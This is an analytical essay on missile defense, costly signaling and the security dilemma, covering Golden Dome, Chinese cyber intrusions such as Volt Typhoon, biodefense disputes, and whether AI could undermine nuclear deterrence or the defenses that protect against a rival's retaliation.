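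Worst-case planning also helps explain Brown's remark. A government that assumes the worst about its rival is not much reassured when the rival stops building, because the rival could start again. This is partly why the United States kept adding multiple warheads after 1972. McNamara's critics and supporters may therefore both be right, since a new defense can speed up a buildup even if giving up the defense would not slow it.

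This makes it hard to say how much any one defense contributed. Wohlstetter called the action-reaction theory a "portentous tautology," and he had a point. If its advocates may count a new warhead, a decoy, a rival defense and even a delay in disarmament as reactions, almost any history will fit the theory. We also have no Cold War without Galosh or SDI for comparison. The most convincing cases are ones where a government committed itself in advance to a response, as Russia did over START II, or built something with little purpose other than overcoming a defense, as Britain did with Chevaline.

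### Golden Dome

For two decades, American governments said their interceptors were meant for small states. President Trump dropped that limit in January 2025, when he ordered a defense against missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries." The program is now called Golden Dome. In September 2026 its head, General Michael Guetlein, gave it a more modest priority, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). He said it should first be able to stop an attack by a rogue nation or a "coercive decapitation" attack, meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems. The second, due by 2035, would use newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

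The cost estimates differ because they describe different systems. Trump first estimated $175 billion, and Guetlein estimates $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that carrying out the original order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) notes that the CBO called this "one illustrative approach" because the administration had not shared its design. Even at that price, the shield would probably fail to stop an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

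The largest expense is a fleet of 7,800 satellites that would attack missiles in the three to five minutes after launch. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* explains that the satellites must orbit low to reach the missiles in time, and that drag from the thin air there pulls them down within about five years. The country would have to replace nearly 1,600 of them every year, at $22 million each.

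These satellites would have great trouble passing Nitze's test of cost-effectiveness at the margin. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. The American Physical Society estimated that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*). If each satellite carried one interceptor and cost what the CBO assumed, countering that missile would cost about $35 billion, while a rival could build another missile for a tiny fraction of that.

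The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and accuses unnamed nuclear powers of planning to strike first and then use their defenses against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike." Kent and Glaser made nearly the same argument. In 1967 Kosygin had told Johnson that offensive weapons were the real problem, but by 2025 Moscow was using the American theory to criticize an American president's program. The two governments repeated the complaint in May 2026, when they called Golden Dome an "obvious threat to strategic stability," according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

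New START had expired that February, removing the last legal limits on American and Russian strategic forces. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused Washington of choosing an arms race by refusing to observe the limits voluntarily, as Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported. Russia could now put more warheads on its existing missiles fairly quickly. If it does, Golden Dome and the end of the treaty will both be possible explanations. Americans who opposed an extension wanted the freedom to respond to China's buildup. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

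China's nuclear buildup, the largest now under way, began before Golden Dome. Its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon predicted in 2021 that it would reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, counts 620 Chinese warheads. SIPRI counted about 600 a year earlier, so there is no sign yet of a jump since Trump's order, although such estimates are rough and new missiles take years to build.

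Earlier American defenses may have contributed to China's buildup. When Washington left the ABM Treaty, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, fewer than the 44 interceptors the United States eventually built. China was in much the same position as Britain had been with its one submarine. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, gives a broader explanation, arguing from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size of the force has depended on whom China's leaders saw as their main adversary. Both explanations could be true, because a force meant to retaliate against the United States would have to get past American interceptors.

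Lamb and Grego think Golden Dome will make all this worse, even though they see no prospect of it working against long-range missiles. They argue that rivals respond to what a defense might become, and that a program with an enormous budget and a goal of stopping every missile gives them reason to prepare for the worst. They expect more warheads, new weapons that evade or attack the defense, and crises in which both sides rely more on fast automated decisions. The history of Tallinn and SDI supports their claim that planners react to defenses that don't yet work, but gives less support to their prediction of many more warheads. SDI was at least as ambitious as Golden Dome, and the Soviets answered it mostly with research, decoys and a harder line in negotiations.

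Supporters such as Stone (2026, *A response to the opponents of space-based interceptors in Golden Dome*) argue that the threat is now real and that the United States may finally have the technology and political will to meet it. The best case for the system is Guetlein's narrower version. A defense against a strike on the country's leaders would help preserve the United States' ability to retaliate, much as interceptors around missile silos would. Kent and Thaler thought that a modest defense against small nuclear powers need not erode first-strike stability. If China was going to build a thousand warheads anyway, as Trachtenberg and colleagues' reading of the Cold War would suggest, the United States would gain little by forgoing missile defense.

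That case is reasonable for the first stage but much weaker for thousands of armed satellites, which would orbit over Russia and China as well as North Korea. Russia and China also have to plan for the full system described in the presidential order, because a later administration could return to it. But they may have some reason to wait before responding. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that contractors have passed only ground tests of the space interceptors, that flight tests are due to begin in 2027, and that in November a Republican-led committee cut deeply into Trump's $17 billion request for the program.

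## Why might a rival read protection as preparation for attack?

A Russian or Chinese planner studying Golden Dome can count satellites and interceptors but has to guess why the United States wants them. During the Cold War, critics of civil defense expected Soviet leaders to interpret American shelters as preparation for an attack.

People draw this kind of conclusion about weapons too. In January 1939, Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming only to defend Germany. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, so it could not need more weapons for defense. "What then did she want them for?" Chamberlain's suspicion was correct, but the same reasoning can be badly mistaken when a country is more frightened than it looks.

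### Jervis's two questions

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when a country can make itself safer without endangering others. He thought it depended on whether defense has the advantage over offense and whether observers can tell the two apart.

Defense has the advantage when holding territory is easier than taking it. In Jervis's account, neither side has much reason to start an arms race if a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of offense, or to strike first in a crisis if waiting for an attack is no worse than launching one.

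Whether observers can tell defense from offense matters more for judging intent. If the weapons that protect a country are useless for attacking, a peaceful country can buy only those, and a neighbor that buys other kinds reveals its aggressive intent. Fortifications are almost purely defensive because they cannot cross a border. Russia's railways are another example. Their rails were farther apart than those of neighboring countries, which made it harder for any army, including Russia's own, to move supplies across the border.

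Together, the two questions produce four situations:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Most dangerous, because peaceful states have to act like aggressors | Rivals alarm each other, but both can be fairly safe |
| Easy to tell apart | Aggression is possible, but others get some warning | Safest |

Jervis knew that the distinction has exceptions, since aggressors want protection too. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter Germany, and would rethink their foreign policies. The forts could not attack anyone, but they would make it easier for Germany to expand eastward. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops.

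Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Between the world wars, most statesmen considered a weapon offensive if it threatened civilians. But when neither side can protect its civilians, a missile aimed at a city is defensive, because a country can credibly threaten to use it only in response to an attack. Shelters and interceptors around cities become offensive, because a country that no longer feared retaliation could use its own missiles to demand concessions. Jervis still counted hardened missile silos and warning systems as defensive, much as Schelling had.

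Governments tend to miss how their precautions look from abroad. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggression. Any nation that felt threatened by it, he said, should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one is chasing them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. A government that thinks this way will treat a rival's complaint about its defenses as an admission of aggressive intent.

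### How shelters make a threat believable

Sometimes a government wants its rival to be alarmed. Anyone can make a threat, so a country that wants others to believe it may do something that a bluffer would find too expensive. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts these costly signals by when the country pays and whether the cost depends on what it does next. Earlier scholars had described sunk costs and tied hands, and Quek added the other two:

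| Signal | When the country pays | Does the cost depend on what it does next? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a military base in an ally's territory |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining that base |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it backs down | A public vow that voters would punish a leader for breaking |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it follows through | Bomb shelters for civilians |

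The money a country spends on shelters is wasted unless war comes. In a war, the shelters save lives, so the country gets some value for its money even if they don't improve its chances of winning.

In a simplified version of Quek's model, a country will fight when challenged if

p·v − c + δm > 0

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what is in dispute, c is the cost of the war, m is what it has already spent on the signal, and δ is the share of that spending it would recover by fighting. Suppose a country has an even chance of winning something worth 100, and a war would cost it 60. It would lose 10 on average by fighting, so a threat to fight is a bluff. If it has spent 20 on shelters that would reduce its losses by 15, it would gain 5 on average. The 20 does not affect the decision, because the country has spent it either way.

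Some American officials treated Soviet shelters as evidence of Moscow's intentions. Carl Spaatz, a former Air Force chief of staff, thought that shelter building could be "one of the most significant indicators" of them. Quek also finds reducible costs in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When Kennedy announced a naval blockade, he also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and that report was among those that reached Khrushchev just before he proposed a settlement on October 26. (The KGB later put similar hospital preparations on its list of warning signs.) But Khrushchev had also learned that American forces were on high alert and that an American journalist expected an invasion, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report mattered.

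Shelters protect people in any war, whoever starts it. Building them suggests that a government thinks war is fairly likely, but both frightened and aggressive governments could think that. Shelters also make a government's threats more believable without showing that it wants to threaten anyone. Broyles and Wigner tried to distinguish fear from aggression by contrasting China's shelters with Soviet evacuation plans.

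### Quek's experiments

In December 2017, Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them read that Country X was threatening to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one type of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Roughly 140 people saw each version. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

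| Signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Sunk costs and tied hands made the threat more believable than a costless one only when the cost was high. Installment costs made no clear difference. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. Quek suggests that people found this low-cost threat reasonable because X could get its money back by carrying it out, and that a small signal of another type may look half-hearted.

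The results are less favorable to reducible costs than they first appear, because the stronger effect of these costs comes partly from their low rating in the costless version. In all four costless versions, X had given up nothing and stood to lose nothing, so the ratings should have been about the same. Instead they ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, evidently because of the wording. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost for any signal except reducible costs. At the high cost, the ratings for reducible costs and tied hands were nearly equal.

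The experiment also differed from actual civil defense. The instructions in the supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* do not mention shelters. Under them, X "gets back a value of" 2 or 10 if it fulfills its threat, which is a full refund, whereas shelters might save much less than they cost. X had also openly threatened war. When a country builds shelters without threatening anyone, its rival has to guess whether a threat is coming.

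A survey of citizens can show how individuals judge a simple threat, but not how a government would, because governments have intelligence reports, long histories with their rivals, and agencies that disagree with each other. Quek cites a study in which political elites responded to costly signals much as the public did, which makes survey results somewhat more useful for predicting how individual leaders might think. But leaders often see only what their organizations pass on, which can be misleading, as Gordievsky's account of the KGB suggests.

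### Why it is hard to look peaceful

A country that builds defenses only for its own safety wants its rivals to believe it is peaceful. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) used a laboratory experiment at Purdue University to test how well people can reassure each other. Nearly all of the 321 participants were undergraduates.

Participants played a two-round game in pairs, many times, and chose in each round whether to cooperate. The computer made each player benign or hostile. In the second round, benign players earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents if only their partner did. For hostile players, these two amounts were reversed. Either type earned nothing for cooperating with a partner who didn't, and 33 cents if neither cooperated. The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. Players knew their own type, but they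 knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three.

The game came from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who had argued that two peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other. They need a first step that is risky enough that an aggressor would rather cheat immediately than take it, but safe enough for a peaceful state to try.

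Kydd was right about the direction of the effect. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was benign. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 percent of those moves, but few benign players were willing to risk cooperating.

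But reassurance worked much less often than the theory predicted. Across all levels of trust, benign pairs cooperated in the second round only a little over 40 percent of the time at the best stakes. With high initial trust, the rate peaked at 54 percent. When trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes. Benign players were sometimes more suspicious than was good for them, refusing to cooperate first 43 percent of the time in conditions where doing so would have left them better off.

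Students playing for small sums of money are a poor substitute for governments with nuclear weapons. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials, who presumably have more experience with such problems, should respond to the stakes in the same direction as the students did, though they concede that officials might cooperate more often. The students also knew the exact payoffs and the odds that their partner was hostile. Governments know neither, which probably makes reassurance harder.

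Buying only defensive weapons often fails to reassure a rival, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. A peaceful country takes a risk by relying on such weapons if they are a poor value, but if they are a good value, many aggressive countries will buy them too, so the purchase reveals little. It may also be unclear whom the defense is for. Yoder argues that showing a willingness to fight is generally easier than showing peaceful intentions, partly because a rising power has good reason to behave well until it is stronger.

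This is a particular problem for a country that might gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied Quek's categories to AI policy and listed large investments in AI testing facilities among the possible sunk costs. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that sunk costs can show restraint here. Both a peaceful and an aggressive country would want to avoid an attack before gaining the advantage. The aggressive one has more to gain from waiting, so it would be at least as willing to pay. The country's intentions might also change once it had the power to dominate others.

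### How much should a defense change an observer's mind?

Whether a rival reads protection as preparation for attack depends on how many peaceful countries would build the same thing. In a made-up example, an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is aggressive. Aggressive states build a certain defense 90 percent of the time, and the observer learns that the rival is building it.

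Among 100 such rivals, 20 would be aggressive, and 18 of those would build the defense. If peaceful states build it 60 percent of the time, 48 of the 80 peaceful rivals would build it too, so 18 of the 66 builders, or about 27 percent, would be aggressive. If peaceful states build it only 10 percent of the time, 8 peaceful rivals would build it, and 18 of the 26 builders, or about 69 percent, would be aggressive.

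| How often peaceful states build the defense | Chance the rival is aggressive if it builds | Chance if it does not build |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |

Aggressive states behave the same way in every row, and only the behavior of peaceful states changes. A rival therefore learns little about a country from a measure that every country has reason to take. Criminals attack hospital computers all over the world, so both peaceful and aggressive governments have reason to repair them. Few peaceful governments would evacuate their cities when there was no crisis, so a rival would learn more from an evacuation.

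Observers may disagree about how peaceful states behave. The Federation of American Scientists compared Soviet civil defense spending with Western Europe's, in effect arguing that peaceful states build shelters too. An American might have found the Soviet program stranger than a Swiss observer would, because the United States had built few shelters while Switzerland was building them for nearly its whole population.

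The starting belief matters too, so two governments can reason correctly about the same program and still reach very different conclusions. An observer who already thought there was a 60 percent chance that the rival was aggressive would raise that estimate to 69 percent after seeing a defense that 60 percent of peaceful states build. That is as suspicious as the first observer became after seeing a defense that few peaceful states build.

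The calculation covers only intent. A defense may weaken a rival's ability to retaliate even if it reveals nothing about its owner's plans. If the rival's planners think there is a 20 percent chance of aggression, they have more to fear once retaliation is less certain.

### Breaking into networks to defend them

In cyber defense, a country may break into a rival's network to protect itself. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes how the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) dealt with a group of Chinese hackers that it called Byzantine Candor. The agency's defenders asked its own hackers for help, and they broke into infrastructure that the Chinese group used, then into five computers from which it launched its operations. There they found the source code of the group's tools and information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. Defenders could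 use these findings to recognize and block later intrusions.

Buchanan argues that other countries may need defensive intrusions even more than the United States and its partners, which can learn a good deal by monitoring the main routes of internet traffic. This answers a possible objection that only the most sophisticated countries could use intrusions to defend themselves.

He compares these operations to stationing troops inside a potential enemy's territory to watch for an invasion. The troops might help with defense, but their presence would itself be an invasion. Governments tolerate spying more readily than foreign troops, but an intruder who can read files may also be able to damage the system, or learn how to do so later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma* notes that every intrusion into an important network is threatening, and cites Stuxnet, the computer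 worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as an example of what a prepared attack can do.

According to a Lawfare review of Buchanan's book, attackers need to get into foreign networks in advance, and so do defenders who want the best protection. The result is a cycle in which states break in whenever they can and treat other states' break-ins as threats.

Since defenders and attackers both break into foreign networks, discovering an intrusion should not much change a government's view of the intruder's intentions. The discovery can still be alarming, because the intruder is now in a position to do harm. The Byzantine Candor case shows that a defensive motive can be genuine, but not that Beijing misread this operation. Much of cyber defense doesn't require breaking into anything. A government can fix flaws in its own software without touching a foreign network, although the AI models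 that help find those flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could also help an attacker exploit them.

### Biodefense and its accusers

Biological research is even harder to classify, because scientists who want to protect people from a disease often have to grow the germ and study how it spreads. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows research on protection against them. A laboratory's work can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

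On September 4, 2001, The New York Times disclosed several secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see how easily terrorists could do the same. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, to test the American vaccine against it. The factory made only harmless microbes, and officials said all the projects were defensive. Some arms control specialists replied that the Biological Weapons Convention also bans devices for delivering germs, and that the United States would have been outraged to find another country secretly building one. Weeks earlier, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have introduced inspections.

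The American explanation was plausible, because the Soviet Union had run a huge biological weapons program in violation of the treaty, and defenders needed to understand what it had made. But few peaceful countries build copies of germ bombs, so to a suspicious observer the bomblet was much better evidence of plans to attack than a vaccine program would be. The Soviets had also given people reason to doubt innocent explanations by hiding much of their weapons work inside a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization.

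In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had been funding laboratories there since 2005 through a program that grew out of efforts to secure Soviet weapons. Washington said the money paid for safer storage of germs and better detection of outbreaks. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine. In November, Russia asked the council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

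Many countries monitor diseases, so the laboratories were weak evidence of hostile intent. Russia was also trying to justify a war it had already started, and it is unclear whether its leaders believed the charge. The episode is therefore poor evidence that protective research frightened Moscow, but it shows that a government can use such research to accuse a rival whether or not it is afraid.

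## Which defenses against AI would weaken a rival's power to retaliate?

Protecting Americans can leave a rival worse off even if the rival is sure that the United States means no harm. The Cold War objection to interceptors and shelters applies to an AI defense only if the defense takes away something the rival relies on to deter or coerce.

Nuclear weapons are a rival's most obvious means of retaliation. China also seems to rely on being able to disrupt American infrastructure through computer networks. Most civil defenses against AI hardly affect nuclear retaliation, but securing power and water systems does reduce the threat of disruption.

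### Volt Typhoon

The main documented evidence of this threat is a long series of break-ins by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies say is sponsored by the Chinese government. In February 2024, the Transportation Security Administration announced that CISA and its partners had confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transportation and water organizations (TSA, 2024). CISA (2024) concluded that the hackers wanted to be in position to disrupt or destroy infrastructure "in the event of a major crisis or conflict." *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign to mid-2021. It may be older, since TechRadar's *Chinese Volt Typhoon hackers were able to infiltrate US critical infrastructure systems* reports that the agencies found the group had been inside some networks for at least five years.

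The hackers have been hard to remove. In early 2024, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the group was using. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group then relied more on a method that researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen call Silent Train. The hackers link compromised home routers and office equipment into a chain, route their traffic through it for about four hours on average, and then take it apart. They can build a new chain in less than two minutes. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims and does not think it has found them all.

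In December 2024, Chinese officials told an American delegation that the Volt Typhoon intrusions were connected to American support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Schneier quotes in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The remarks were ambiguous, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. Kania (2025) notes in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that public reports leave it unclear whether China meant to punish, coerce or deter.

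The political scientist Fiona Cunningham (2022) suggests in *Strategic Substitution* why China would want such access. After American bombers mistakenly hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China looked for new ways to pressure the United States. Cunningham says in *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* that Chinese officials doubted that threatening to use nuclear weapons first would work against another nuclear power, and that catching up in conventional forces would have taken too long. Cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles were quicker to develop, and threats to use them were easier to believe because the weapons would do less damage. If she is right, China keeps nuclear weapons mainly to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and relies on the other weapons for leverage in a limited war over Taiwan.

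Nobody knows how much damage Volt Typhoon could do, but attacks by Iranian hackers, who are probably less capable, provide some evidence. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) reports that in July at least 12 states described attacks on water and wastewater utilities, some of which lost pressure. In August, The Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. Ferren thinks these attacks understate the threat to American infrastructure. Still, even dozens of such outages at once would do far less harm than the missiles on one submarine. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called the record of using sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously."

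Cyber access is also easier to lose than a missile force. China can lose some of it whenever a utility replaces an old router. If Chinese leaders expected to lose much of it soon, they would have some reason to use it early in a crisis.

### What each defense takes away

The effects below are rough judgments, because nobody has measured most of them.

| Defense | Effect on nuclear retaliation | Effect on cyber disruption | Could a rival see it? |
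|---|---|---|---|
| Securing software and utilities | Almost none | Large where repairs reach, but never complete | Partly, as intruders lose access |
| Backup and recovery systems | Slight | Moderate to large, through shorter outages | Mostly not |
| Pathogen detection and stockpiles | Slight | None | Mostly |
| Protection against disinformation | None | Slight, through less panic | Mostly |
| Emergency planning | Slight, unless it includes shelters or evacuation | Moderate | Yes |
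| AI-assisted air and missile defense | Small against a large arsenal, possibly large against a small or damaged one | None | Interceptors yes, better software no |

Securing software and utilities would reduce China's leverage. In *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, Ferren, Segal and Doshi aim to "deny China leverage over American decision-making." They recommend hardening software with AI tools, making vendors liable for insecure products, and setting mandatory standards for critical industries. They expect China to keep finding ways in, but with more difficulty, and without one intrusion spreading to thousands of victims. China could then still cause outages but could not count on causing many at once.

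Chinese hackers would notice some of this work because they would lose connections they had been using. But if they were saving a software flaw for wartime, they might not learn that someone had fixed it until they tried to use it.

Repairs to military networks mainly help American forces fight. According to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, Volt Typhoon broke into American military installations overseas and showed that it could sabotage them. The repairs do nothing to stop a Chinese missile, but where they protect the systems that carry nuclear orders, they also preserve the American ability to retaliate, much as hardened silos do.

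Backups limit the damage intruders can do, but they don't remove the intruders. An attack that would have closed a power plant for four days closes it for only one if the operators can restart it from clean copies of their control software. Copies don't help if the attack wrecks a generator, so utilities also need spare parts. Outsiders can rarely tell how fast a utility would recover, particularly if it keeps its backups offline. Backups are therefore unlikely to alarm a rival, but a rival might also attempt blackmail without realizing that they had made its threat much weaker.

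Disease monitoring, masks and clean indoor air do not protect against blast or malware. Medical stockpiles would save some survivors of a nuclear attack, but would soon run out if many cities were hit. These measures could greatly weaken only biological retaliation, and a rival could hardly complain about losing that, since the Biological Weapons Convention bans it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) suggest something like traditional civil defense, with rapid countermeasures to chemical and biological weapons spread around the country, because AI may put such weapons within reach of small groups, a danger that China shares. A large secret stock of vaccine against one rare germ would look more threatening than a stock of masks, because its owner might be planning to use the germ.

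Protection against disinformation weakens foreign influence campaigns and could reduce panic after a cyberattack, but it has no effect on missiles. Some of these protections may even make nuclear forces more reliable. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point warns that AI could produce deepfakes of key people in a country's nuclear chain of command. Better ways of checking who is speaking would make it harder to fake an order.

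Emergency preparations matter most in a long power cut, when people need stored food, generators and waterworks that staff can run by hand. They would also save some people after a nuclear attack who would otherwise die from thirst, cold or untreated injuries. But they would not save people near the explosions, and a country that lost its ten largest cities would have suffered unacceptable damage however well the rest of it coped. Evacuating cities in a crisis is the main emergency measure that could weaken a rival's power to retaliate, for the reasons that worried Drell.

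The old objection applies directly to missile defense, because its purpose is to stop nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy expects AI to help predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and speed up decisions. But the software needs reliable training data, and rivals can conceal their decoys or stage misleading tests. He and Lalwani think American defenses would probably stop a single long-range missile but do much worse against a barrage. The effect of these defenses therefore depends on how many warheads the rival can launch, as it did when Britain had one submarine at sea to face Moscow's interceptors.

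Rivals can watch new interceptors and radars being built over several years, but they can't easily see when the software of existing interceptors improves. A cautious planner may assume more improvement than there has been.

Air defense often does less to weaken a rival's power to retaliate. Ukraine has attacked Russia's nuclear bombers with dozens of small, cheap drones. A country that protects its air bases from such an attack preserves its own ability to retaliate. Air defenses around cities would stop some bombers and cruise missiles, but most Russian and Chinese nuclear warheads would arrive on ballistic missiles.

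The civil measures together would thus reduce China's cyber leverage much more than its nuclear leverage. But Cunningham says that if China lost confidence in cyberattacks and its other non-nuclear threats, it "might reconsider the nuclear option." The large satellite constellations that the United States is planning will weaken another of those threats, China's anti-satellite weapons. Still, Cunningham has found little evidence that China is moving toward using nuclear weapons first. She attributes the acceleration of its nuclear program since 2019 mainly to changes in who influences nuclear strategy within China. The risk is worth watching, but it seems a weak reason to leave American water systems open to attack.

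### Could AI defeat a nuclear arsenal?

These judgments assume that a rival's nuclear forces would survive an attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether AI changes this matters more than which country builds AGI first. The winner of the race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, but if deterrence fails, a country with AGI could disable a rival's arsenal and then threaten that rival without fear of reprisal. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which to expect. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology, and nobody can hack them directly because they are not on a network, but AI might still find a way into the systems that transmit launch orders.

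Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more doubtful. They see serious obstacles to each of three ways a country could defeat a second strike: destroying all of its rival's weapons, disabling the communications that control them, or shooting down the missiles. An attacker would also have to succeed the first time, without having run a realistic test.

Submarines are the hardest targets. AI could help find them by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes. But the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one submarine could fail.

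Missile launchers on trucks are more exposed. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at searching such data, which could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to bomb. The launchers' owners can respond fairly cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving faster.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney writes that governments can disconnect nuclear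 command systems completely from outside networks. Delaney also considers a more exotic attack, in which tiny AI-guided drones block missile launchers with small explosions, but thinks dozens of warheads might survive it.

The most detailed case on the other side is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to find launchers and submarines, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would also let it use smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could cut deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one.

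The weak point in Pimpale's argument is the cost of interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and the defender gains the advantage when the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal. The gap is much wider for interceptors in orbit. Estimates for Golden Dome imply that countering one more missile now takes about $35 billion worth of satellites, which would still cost $3.5 billion after a tenfold reduction.

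Much depends on how quickly the threatened country can adapt. According to the Modern War Institute essay, AI should help those hiding weapons as well as those looking for them, for example by running underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. But some adaptations are slow. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, as Generous and colleagues note. They worry that AI could leave the United States itself unable to respond to an attack, so they would prepare many different ways of retaliating, though they admit that this could start an arms race. Winter-Levy concedes that the United States became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s because the Soviets were slow to adapt, but it was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

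The doubts are strongest where an attacker would have to build a large system, such as a network of ocean sensors, because this takes years and rivals can see it happening. They are weaker where AI only has to make better use of data that a country already collects. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not know such a breakthrough had occurred, so they would have no reason to change how they move their launchers.

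Fear of a breakthrough could be dangerous even if no breakthrough came. Goldstein and Salib think a frightened government might let more officers order a launch, or adopt a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps canceling the order. A weaker state could even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defense could stop. All of these measures would increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

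### How small protections add up

Pimpale observes that the better a country's missile defense is, the fewer of its rival's weapons it has to destroy in a first strike. Shelters and emergency services could further reduce the harm from any retaliatory weapons that got through.

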